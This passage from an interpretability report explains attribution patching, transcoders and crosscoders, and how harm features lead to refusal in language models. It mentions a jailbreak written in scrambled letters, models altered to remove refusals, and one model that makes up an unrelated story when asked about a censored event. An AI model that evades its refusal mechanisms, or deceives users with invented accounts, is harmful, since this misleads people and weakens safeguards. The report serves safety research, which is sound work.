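With enough points, this gives the exact total effect of a single feature, because adding up slope times distance along the path gives the total change in height. In the example, the slope below *H* = 2 is 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.35, since *B* offsets most of what *R* loses in that range. Above 2, the slope is 1.1. The average from 0 to 4 is 0.725, and 0.725 × 4 = 2.9, the true drop. Ten points at 0, 0.4, 0.8, …, 3.6 are enough to get this result, because five have a slope of 0.35 and five have a slope of 1.1, if the slope at the corner, *H*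 = 2, counts as 1.1.

The extra accuracy requires more passes. As Marks and colleagues explain, two features cannot share a pass if one depends on the other, so the number of passes grows with the number of points and with the depth of the model. Features in the same layer can share a pass, but if they all fade out together, the slope for each reflects the absence of the others, and the result is no longer exact for any one of them.

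Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, on sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. The plain gradient was accurate for most features. It was too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where averaging improved it a good deal. If the same pattern holds for refusal, plain attribution patching would make early harm features look less important than they are and late refusal features relatively more so. (Marks and colleagues, like Hanna and Mueller, call this total effect the "indirect effect".)

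### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

An overestimate like the one for *H* does little harm when a researcher is listing candidates, because an exact run will correct it, but a feature that mistakenly scores near zero never gets an exact run, so the error remains. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives, both of which affect indirect routes.

One source of error is saturated attention. An attention head scores the tokens it can read and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head reads two tokens and scores "bomb" 8 points above the other, which gives "bomb" a weight of 0.9997. If the score for "bomb" then falls by 10 points, the gradient predicts that the weight will drop by only 0.003, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point. The weight actually drops by 0.88, to 0.12. A harm feature on a word of the request can affect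 the reply only through attention, so this error could hide a large part of its effect. The error arises only when the feature changes the attention weights, because the attention step is linear if the feature changes just the information being copied.

AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, addresses this by computing the attention step exactly. A head's attention scores come from a query vector at the reading position and a key vector at each position it can read. AtP\* calculates the new attention weights with the replaced query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it removed most of the misses among attention components. However, AtP\* corrects only the estimated effects of the queries and keys themselves.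 The gradient for a sparse feature further upstream still passes through the saturated curve, unless the researcher applies the same correction to each connection from the feature to a head.

The other cause is cancellation. When a feature's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make a large relative error in the total. Suppose a feature in layer 3 of a ten-layer model raises the refuse-minus-comply difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through layer 7, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, as a decrease of 1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

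AtP\* deals with this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, leaving the pass that blocks the feature's own layer out of the count. In the example, blocking layer 7 leaves only the direct effect, 2.0. Blocking layer 3, the feature's own layer, gives zero, and blocking any of the other eight layers gives 0.02. The total is 2.16, and dividing by nine gives 0.24. This is close to 0.2 partly by luck, but the feature is no longer near the bottom of the list.

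Kramár and colleagues checked three neurons that this procedure had recovered. In two, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so it must have been missed for another reason, perhaps because two indirect routes cancel each other. Cancellation also depends heavily on the prompt, and the procedure helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

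Both remedies can still miss components, so the researchers added a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the list and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component the list missed.

### How accurate the estimates are

In an early test, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact edge effects in a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as the exact effects. Even so, keeping the highest-scoring edges recovered circuits that researchers had already mapped by hand, and on average over three tasks it did so better than a much slower search with exact patching. Attribution patching can therefore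 identify important edges even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate.

The sign of the effect is easier to get right, at least for sparse features. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested features in four models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B, on tasks such as recalling capitals and doing simple sums. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for a linear probe that read the feature at the last token. Part of that gap arises because the probe predicts no change for features that are active only on earlier tokens, and those predictions counted as wrong. When Gemma 2 9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that a statistical ranking put first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating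 the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. A single backward pass had roughly predicted both results.

Guo and colleagues also pushed features beyond their natural range. When they increased a feature by up to its highest observed strength, the gradient still predicted the sign of the effect correctly in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, most predictions of the effect per unit were off by more than half its true value. Experiments on refusal often use strengths like this, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their bomb-making feature, so gradients are of little use for predicting their results.

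For attention heads, the size of the error varies enormously with the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured it on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. They also proposed a correction. The plain estimate assumes a constant slope, and the largest part of what it leaves out is

½ × (change in activation)² × (curvature),

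where curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. For an activation with many entries, the curvature is a table of second derivatives called the Hessian. Building the whole table would be impractical, but the correction needs only its value along the direction of the change, which takes one more backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the distance into steps and correct at each one. The table gives some of their results. The names task is the one with Mary and John from Wang and colleagues, and the facts task asks for a factual completion.

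| Model and task | Plain estimate | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too slow |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too slow |

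"Too slow" here means about 25 days per task on one GPU. The correction works very well on the names task in Llama but hardly at all on facts, where errors of around 50% remain. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for the correction to handle.

Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error arises in the response of later layers rather than in the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times larger than the curvature of that function and almost uncorrelated with it. For example, one attention head in layer 4 of GPT-2 helps the model detect that a name has occurred twice, and it affects the answer through later heads. It had the seventh-largest true effect, but the plain estimate was more than four times too small and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up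 to 12th.

The size of the curvature correction divided by the plain estimate can serve as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, flagging components where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although nearly two-thirds of the flagged components were fine. This warning would fail for *H*. Because *B* is inactive around *H* = 4, the slope there is constant, so the curvature is zero and the estimate of 4.4 looks reliable. Correcting in five steps gives 3.2, because the last two steps start below *H* = 2, where *B* is active. Real activation functions are smoother than the one in the example, but a backup that is far from activating would still have little effect on the curvature.

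A different approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt most errors have the same sign. They measure 256 neurons per layer exactly. Some of these are a sample spread evenly across high and low estimates, and they use the sample's median error to correct the estimate for every neuron they did not measure. The rest are the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. The sample needs to be spread evenly, because when they took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

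Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over a large dataset does not remove them. If *H* is about 4 on every harmful prompt, each estimate is too high by 1.5, and so is the average. Zhang and colleagues measured exact effects on a few prompts to learn each attention head's typical error on factual completions. Subtracting that error cut the error in the averages by 75 to 79%. On the names task in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. They have not yet tried it on sparse features.

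The worst result comes from robotics. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and compared the estimated effect of individual layers with the exact effect. The correlation between the two was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.49). When the direction was swapped, the estimates for four of π0.5's layers were close to zero or slightly positive, but the exact effects were strongly negative. The underestimates were again most pronounced in early layers. Wulff and Cangelosi patched the attention output of whole layers, which is a much larger change than removing one feature, so estimates for sparse features should be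 more accurate. Still, a researcher who had only the estimates could not have told which model's were accurate.

### From an estimate to a claim about a safety feature

None of these accuracy tests used harmful requests. Researchers have applied the methods to refusal, including the circuits through which steering makes a model refuse, but error rates measured on verb agreement or capital cities may not apply there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating large attribution scores as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation, which seems like the minimum for safety features.

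A study claiming that a harm feature works mainly through a refusal feature should ablate the harm feature exactly, in the same model, on prompts that weren't used to select it. If the claim is about steering, the test should use the same steering strength. Checking 100 shortlisted features on 50 prompts takes 5,000 runs, which is feasible for most open models. Direct logit attribution then gives the direct effect, and subtracting it from the exact total gives the indirect effect, with the final rescaling held fixed in both. To show that the indirect effect goes through the refusal feature, the study needs one more run per prompt, with the harm feature removed and the refusal feature held at its original value.

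A claim that a group of features doesn't matter needs different evidence, because a feature with a real effect may still get a low score. This is a particular concern in early layers and for features on the words of the request, where the known errors tend to hide real effects. A study could measure the exact effects of a random sample of low-scoring features, or use the upper limit from Kramár and colleagues. The sample would also show how well the estimates match exact effects at each depth. Without that check, a comparison between early harm features and late refusal features may reflect the method's accuracy more than how the model works.

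Finally, features that pass individually can fail as a group. Hanna and Mueller used integrated gradients to select the features that Pythia-70M uses to process two types of ambiguous sentence, then ablated nearly everything else. For one type, the selected features reproduced 20% of the model's preference between two continuations. For the other, they produced 348% of it, probably because the selection missed many features that push the opposite way. An account of refusal built from high-scoring features should be tested the same way, since overlooking a feature that promotes compliance would make the model look safer than it is.

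## Transcoders, crosscoders and what each counts as a direct path

The slopes in attribution patching describe one prompt at a time. If an MLP layer lies between two features, the slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one depends on which neurons in that layer are active, which varies from prompt to prompt. A sparse autoencoder doesn't solve this, because it only lists the features present before and after the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate some later feature. English surnames might also activate the later feature, and on other prompts the Polish feature might be active without activating it. To find out from the weights, a researcher would have to follow each feature through a very large number of neurons, each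 with its own nonlinearity.

Dunefsky and colleagues instead replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network that predicts the layer's output from its input *x* using a small number of active features:

*z*ᵢ = max(0, *v*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

predicted output = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Here *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*. The encoder vector *v*ᵢ determines what the feature responds to, the decoder vector *d*ᵢ is what the feature writes to the residual stream, and *b*ᵢ and *c* are constants. Training penalises the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, plus the total strength of the features. A sparse autoencoder has the same structure but learns to reproduce its input, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

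Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as autoencoder features. Researchers who didn't know which features were which found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random autoencoder features from Pythia-410M. In GPT-2 small, a handful of transcoder features from one MLP layer recovered most of the model's ability to complete a date range with a later year. Matching that recovery took many more neurons.

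A skip transcoder adds a term, a matrix multiplied by *x*, so the sparse features only have to account for the nonlinear part of the MLP's behaviour.

### The weight of an edge

Take a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* in a later layer, at the same token position. One term in the residual stream that the target reads is *z*ₛ*d*ₛ, the source's strength times its decoder vector. The target takes the dot product of the whole stream with its encoder vector *v*ₜ, so the source's contribution is

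edge weight = *z*ₛ × (*d*ₛ · *v*ₜ).

As before, the scale in the normalisation step stays frozen. The source's strength depends on the prompt, but the dot product is the same for every prompt. If the target is the output, *v*ₜ becomes the vector *w* for the refuse-minus-comply difference, and the formula is direct logit attribution again. In the worked example, *d* · *v* is 0.5 for *H* and *R*, so the edge from *H* to *R* has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

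If the source is on an earlier token, an attention head must carry its output across. The head multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix *O* and by the attention weight *α*, so the contribution becomes *z*ₛ × *α* × (*Od*ₛ · *v*ₜ). This is still linear if *α* is treated as a constant, as Dunefsky and colleagues do.

The dot products can reveal what a feature does before anyone looks at the text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on a feature in GPT-2 small by tracing its inputs back to features whose meaning they could read from the vocabulary. Those features responded to semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. From this, the researchers correctly guessed that the original feature responds to semicolons between academic citations.

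A large dot product does not prove that the model ever uses the connection. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked feature pairs from an 18-layer research model against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, many joined features that were never active together. Such weights are probably a side effect of packing millions of features into one stream. A strong weight from a harm feature to a refusal feature is therefore evidence of a route only if the two are active together on real prompts.

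### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues combine these edges into a graph for a single prompt:

1. Run the model and record every feature's strength, every attention weight and every normalisation scale.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder, then add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a constant vector for each layer and token position. The rebuilt network now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt.
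3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold.
4. Draw a node for each active feature, each input token, each error vector and each output of interest.
5. Compute the edges into each feature and output, which takes one backward pass per target.
6. Add up the influence of each node on the output along every path.
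7. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence.

In the worked example, suppose the constant 1 in *R* = 1 + 0.5*H* comes from an error vector. The graph then has four edges.

| From | To | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | *R* | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 67% |
| Error | *R* | 1.0 | 33% |
| *H* | Output | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 6% |
| *R* | Output | 3 × 2 = 6.0 | 94% |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. With all the shares in a matrix *A*, the one-step paths are in *A*, the two-step paths are in *A*², and so on, so the total influence is

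*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. *H* has an influence of 0.0625 through its direct edge and 0.667 × 0.9375 = 0.625 through *R*, which makes 0.6875. This matches the worked example without the backup, where removing *H* cost 4.4 of the 6.4. The direct share is again 9%.

The match depends on every edge being positive. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values before computing the shares, so influence measures how strongly a node is connected to the output but not whether the node raises or lowers it. A feature whose routes nearly cancel would look important, although removing it would barely change the output. The influences of different nodes also overlap. *R* has 94% and *H* has 69%, which add up to more than 100% because most of *H*'s influence passes through *R*. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn about this double-counting in their graphs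 of image models in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*.

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence and the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Pruning ranks each edge by its share times the influence of its target. In the example, the direct edge from *H* to the output ranks last, with 3% of the total. The default setting would keep it, but a 95% cut-off would delete it. A harm feature with no direct edge in a pruned graph may therefore still have a small direct effect.

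### Why the backup is missing

The backup *B* is inactive on the untouched run, so it has no node in this graph. Like attribution patching, the graph therefore predicts a drop of 4.4 when *H* is removed, but the actual drop is 2.9.

Adding *B* to the graph by hand only partly helps. *B* would have an incoming edge of −3 from *R*, which together with its constant of 2 puts it at −1, below its threshold. But every outgoing edge is multiplied by the strength of *B*, which is zero, so the graph would show what keeps *B* inactive but not what *B* would do if *R* weakened.

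Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case in which features for "can't answer" stay inactive because features for well-known people suppress them. They found the inactive features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and including features active on either. The same approach would find *B*, because *R* and *B* are both 1 on a matching harmless prompt, where *H* is 0. They also suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on, which would find *B* without a second prompt.

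### Checking a route in the original model

The graph describes the rebuilt network, which may respond to changes differently from the original model. To test a path in the graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as predicted.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used such a test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to separate direct from indirect effects. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. In the graphs, features for "accountant" fed features that promote "a" or "an", but the "accountant" features could also have been raising the score of "an" directly. The researchers therefore changed the strength of the "accountant" features twice, once letting everything respond and once holding the other features fixed.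 With the others fixed, ablating the "accountant" features hurt the models' performance less, and multiplying their strength hurt performance as often as it helped, so direct effects alone cannot explain why these features matter.

If attention stays frozen, lowering *H* is almost certain to lower *R* by the predicted amount, because the edge and the experiment use the same linear weight. That result therefore does little to confirm the graph, and the informative test is whether the output then changes as the graph predicts. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the rebuilt network and the original, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each further layer. Graphs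 are therefore least reliable for long chains, such as one from an early harm feature to a refusal feature many layers later.

### Features that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a signal that the model keeps strengthening appears as a new feature in every layer. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With *x*(*k*) as the stream at layer *k*,

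*a*(*k*) = JumpReLU(*V*(*k*)*x*(*k*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = *D*(1→*l*)*a*(1) + *D*(2→*l*)*a*(2) + … + *D*(*l*→*l*)*a*(*l*)

JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The vector *a*(*k*) holds the strengths of the features at layer *k*, *V*(*k*) holds their encoder vectors, and *D*(*k*→*l*) holds their decoder vectors for writing to layer *l*. The prediction for each MLP layer, *ŷ*(*l*), thus includes contributions from every earlier layer's features. An edge from *s* to *t* now uses the sum of everything *s* writes before *t* reads.

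Paths through the graph are much shorter with a cross-layer transcoder than with separate transcoders. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from the input tokens to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. When a prompt asked for the country that goes with Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1.

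Letting a cross-layer feature write directly to later layers is a fair simplification if those layers only repeat an earlier signal, but it is misleading if one of them computes something new. Suppose feature *H* is in layer 10 and feature *R* is in layer 20. In the model, *H* raises *R* by 2, and *R* then adds 4.0 to the refuse-minus-comply difference. A cross-layer feature for *H* can write directly to layer 20. If it adds 1.0 per unit there, it reproduces the layer's output without *R* responding to *H*.

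| Contribution to the difference | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| *H*, written at layer 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *H*, written at layer 20 | – | 4.0 |
| *R*, because of *H* | 4.0 | – |
| *R*, for other reasons | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Direct share of the effect of *H* | 9% | 100% |

Both versions give the right output and, leaving the backup aside, correctly predict what happens when *H* is removed. To find out which version describes the model, a researcher has to remove *H* from the original model while holding the output of layer 20's MLP fixed. The difference then falls by only 0.4, so the other 4.0 passes through that layer.

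Training may favour the misleading version. The sparsity penalty for each feature grows with its activation strength times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating two vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length about 1.41, so letting *H* write to a second layer adds about 0.41 to that length. Activating a separate feature to do the same work would add a whole new penalty term. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network that computes a Boolean function in known steps. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but could turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits.

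Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a cross-layer graph may omit steps the original model takes. In the Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer when separate transcoders were used, but the shorter cross-layer graph left out this interaction. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

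Steering has a related problem. Suppose a researcher adds everything *H* writes, at both layers, to the running model. The real *R* still responds to the addition at layer 10, so the route through layer 20 counts twice, and the difference rises by 0.4 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 8.4 instead of 4.4. To prevent this, Ameisen and colleagues compute the altered MLP outputs in advance for a chosen range of layers and hold them fixed, so only the layers after that range can respond.

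Separate transcoders can also misrepresent the mechanism. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a network that computes absolute values with two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Even on this simple task, a transcoder can learn a different computation.

### What each method counts as direct

A direct edge in an attribution graph covers more than the direct effect defined earlier. It includes every path that avoids other features, even if the path runs through any number of attention heads. If *H* is active on the word "bomb" in the middle of a request, its direct effect on the first word of the reply is zero by the earlier definition. In an attribution graph, *H* may well have a direct edge to that word, because an attention head can copy *H*'s output to the last position.

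| Method | What a direct path can pass through |
|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | The residual stream only |
| Path patching with MLP layers recomputed | The stream and later MLP layers |
| Graph with separate transcoders | The stream and attention heads with frozen weights |
| Graph with skip transcoders | The same, plus the linear part of later MLP layers |
| Graph with a cross-layer transcoder | The stream, frozen attention heads, and any later MLP response that the feature's own decoder vectors reproduce |

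Two studies could report very different direct shares for the same harm feature in the same model and both be right, because they define a direct path differently. A cross-layer transcoder is especially likely to make an early feature look direct, so if its graph still shows a chain of several steps, that is fairly good evidence of an indirect route.

### Frozen attention and error nodes

Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph shows what each head copied but not why it attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out the important step, in which a head finds the word that followed "Aunt" before. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer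 to the token "B" without showing how the model determined that B was right.

A harm feature could work in the same way, by making later heads attend to the dangerous part of a request, and the graph would not count this effect. In the experiment with the hidden word "BOMB", boosting a bomb-making feature produced a refusal only when the attention layers could respond, so at least one safety-relevant effect depends on attention. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention in the experiments that test their graphs, so those tests cannot detect this kind of effect. A researcher who suspects one should repeat the test with attention free to change and compare the results.

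The error vectors are a second gap. They feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the input tokens. In the worked example it is 69%, if *H* depends only on the tokens, because the error vector accounts for the rest. On one test prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares newer ways of training cross-layer transcoders, and its best method scores 0.617, so more than a third of the influence still comes from errors.

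The graph also treats the errors as constants. If *H* caused the whole error of 1 that feeds into *R*, removing *H* would reduce *R* to zero and lower the difference by 6.4 (without the backup), but the graph would still predict a drop of 4.4.

Errors tend to be largest on unusual text, which includes many jailbreaks. Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refused, and refusal features were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the request's words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Attribution graphs may therefore work well on plainly worded harmful requests and fail on disguised ones.

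### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that describes several layers, or several models, with one shared set of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as follows, where *x*(*l*) is the activation at layer *l*:

*f* = ReLU(*V*(1)*x*(1) + *V*(2)*x*(2) + … + *b*)

*x̂*(*l*) = *D*(*l*)*f* + *c*(*l*)

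Each feature has a single strength, an entry of *f*, but a separate decoder vector for each layer. Training penalises the reconstruction error summed over the layers, plus each feature's strength times the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors.

A basic crosscoder reads all the layers at once, so a feature's strength can depend on layer 20 even though the feature also helps to describe layer 10. This means we can't tell from the resulting list of features what caused what. Other versions restore some of the causal order. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads one layer and describes that layer and the ones after it. A strictly causal crosscoder, such as the cross-layer transcoder, predicts only the outputs of later computations.

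A basic crosscoder could also merge *H* and *R*, because it treats activity in different layers as one feature if it occurs on the same inputs, even when the directions differ. If a model almost always refuses the harmful requests in the training text, *H* and *R* will be active together. One crosscoder feature could then represent both, pointing in the harm direction at layer 10 and the refusal direction at layer 20. Removing that feature would stop the model refusing, but wouldn't show whether recognising harm or deciding to refuse was the important part.

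Crosscoders can also shorten causal chains. If a feature in layer 10 responds to something that a crosscoder feature read in layer 1, a researcher can attribute the response to layer 1 without tracing it through the layers in between. Lindsey and colleagues caution that this causal account probably differs from what happens in the model.

In one study of an 18-layer model, most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers around it. Their decoder vectors also changed direction from layer to layer. *fmxcoders* suggests that in standard crosscoders, only one or two layers on average effectively determine a feature's activation, even though the lengths of its decoder vectors are spread evenly across the layers. A long decoder vector at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the feature matters there.

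### Crosscoder studies of chat and safety training

Most safety-relevant crosscoder research compares a model before and after training. Chat training may have added a feature if its decoder vector is near zero for the base model but not for the chat model. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found between four and five thousand features exclusive to each version, out of a million, but could not readily interpret most of them. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to activate too often and respond to several unrelated things.

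Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features also exist in the base model. They can look exclusive to the chat model because the training penalty can shrink a feature's base-model vector to zero. Keeping only the strongest features in each batch, instead of penalising vector length, largely solved the problem. A crosscoder trained this way on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B found several features related to refusal. One was strongly active on "How to build a bomb?" and inactive on a hostile remark about French people, while another showed the opposite pattern.

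To measure how much these features matter, the researchers took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat-specific features, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of the reply, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid and the real chat model, as measured by KL divergence. The other half closed 6%. Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 78%.

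These are total effects, because every layer after layer 13 could change in response. They also cover chat behaviour in general. The researchers left out the first token of each reply, where a refusal often begins, so the figures give little information about how the features affect whether the model refuses.

About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Copying the chat model's activations only on those tokens worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Some of these tokens come just before the reply, where features can affect its first word directly.

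*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied crosscoders to several stages of a model's original training and used integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement at each stage. Of the combined effect of one Pythia-1B feature, for plural nouns that refer to people, 2% came at the stage after one billion training tokens, 68% after four billion and 30% after 286 billion. The paper's "indirect effects" are total effects in this report's terms.

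Newer studies apply crosscoders to models with altered safety behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on narrow datasets and, in a model associated with refusal, labels one crosscoder feature a "safety persona". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different designs. It uses a language model to flag features whose descriptions suggest harmful content or unusual behaviour, then selects some for closer analysis and steering.

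Steering a crosscoder feature at one layer again measures its total effect, so a feature that makes a model refuse could be doing so directly or indirectly.

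## The view that safety features act mainly through later features

Many researchers who study refusal think that a model recognises a harmful request in its early and middle layers, and that a separate, later mechanism turns this recognition into a refusal. On this view, harm features contribute to refusal mainly through their effect on later features.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes refusal in three stages. Early and middle layers compute whether the model should refuse. Middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread it across token positions. Later layers read the signal, and if it is strong enough, the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues intervened on the second stage, so their experiments did not show how the model produces the signal.

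If this account is right, a model should sometimes recognise harm without refusing, and changing its harm features should change its refusal features. Harm features should also lose most of their effect when a researcher holds the refusal features fixed. The evidence for the first two predictions is fairly good, but hardly anyone has tested the third.

### Recognition without refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. They then looked at the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests.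 At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other accepted requests. The activations for refused harmless requests likewise went from resembling those for other harmless requests to resembling those for other refused requests. Over those few tokens, the activations changed from reflecting whether the request was harmful to reflecting whether the model would refuse it.

Comparing averages at the first position gives a harm direction, and comparing them at the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1. Adding either one makes the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone aren't enough to establish that the directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harm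 direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

A request to make a bomb is the better test, because a direction that did nothing would also have left the earlier answer at "No". For the bomb request, the correct answer is "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". The refusal direction apparently promotes refusing words even when they mean that a bomb is harmless. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers called this a "more shallow" way of producing a refusal.

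The same experiment suggests that later layers combine the harm signal with the question to determine the response. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream has a direct effect on the logits that is the same in every context, apart from the final rescaling. Yet adding the harm direction made the models refuse in one context and answer "Certainly" in another, although "Certainly" normally opens a helpful reply. The direct effect alone is unlikely to explain both results.

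Recognition of harm also persists in models that don't refuse. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harm signal stayed largely the same. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) covers 12 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In each model, a single direction could separate harmful from harmless requests. This included base models, which have had no chat training, and models deliberately altered to remove refusals.

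Political censorship shows a similar gap between detecting a topic and acting on it. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes four models that received the same question about a sensitive historical event. A probe on the middle layers identified the topic perfectly in every model, but one model refused, one repeated a state-aligned account, one gave the facts and one made up an unrelated story. Perfect accuracy alone is weak evidence, because probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100%. But when tested on a category of political topic missing from the training data, the real probes still scored 91 to 100%, while the shuffled-label probes fell to chance. An earlier paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), calls the step from detecting a topic to choosing a policy "routing" and argues that safety evaluations often miss it.

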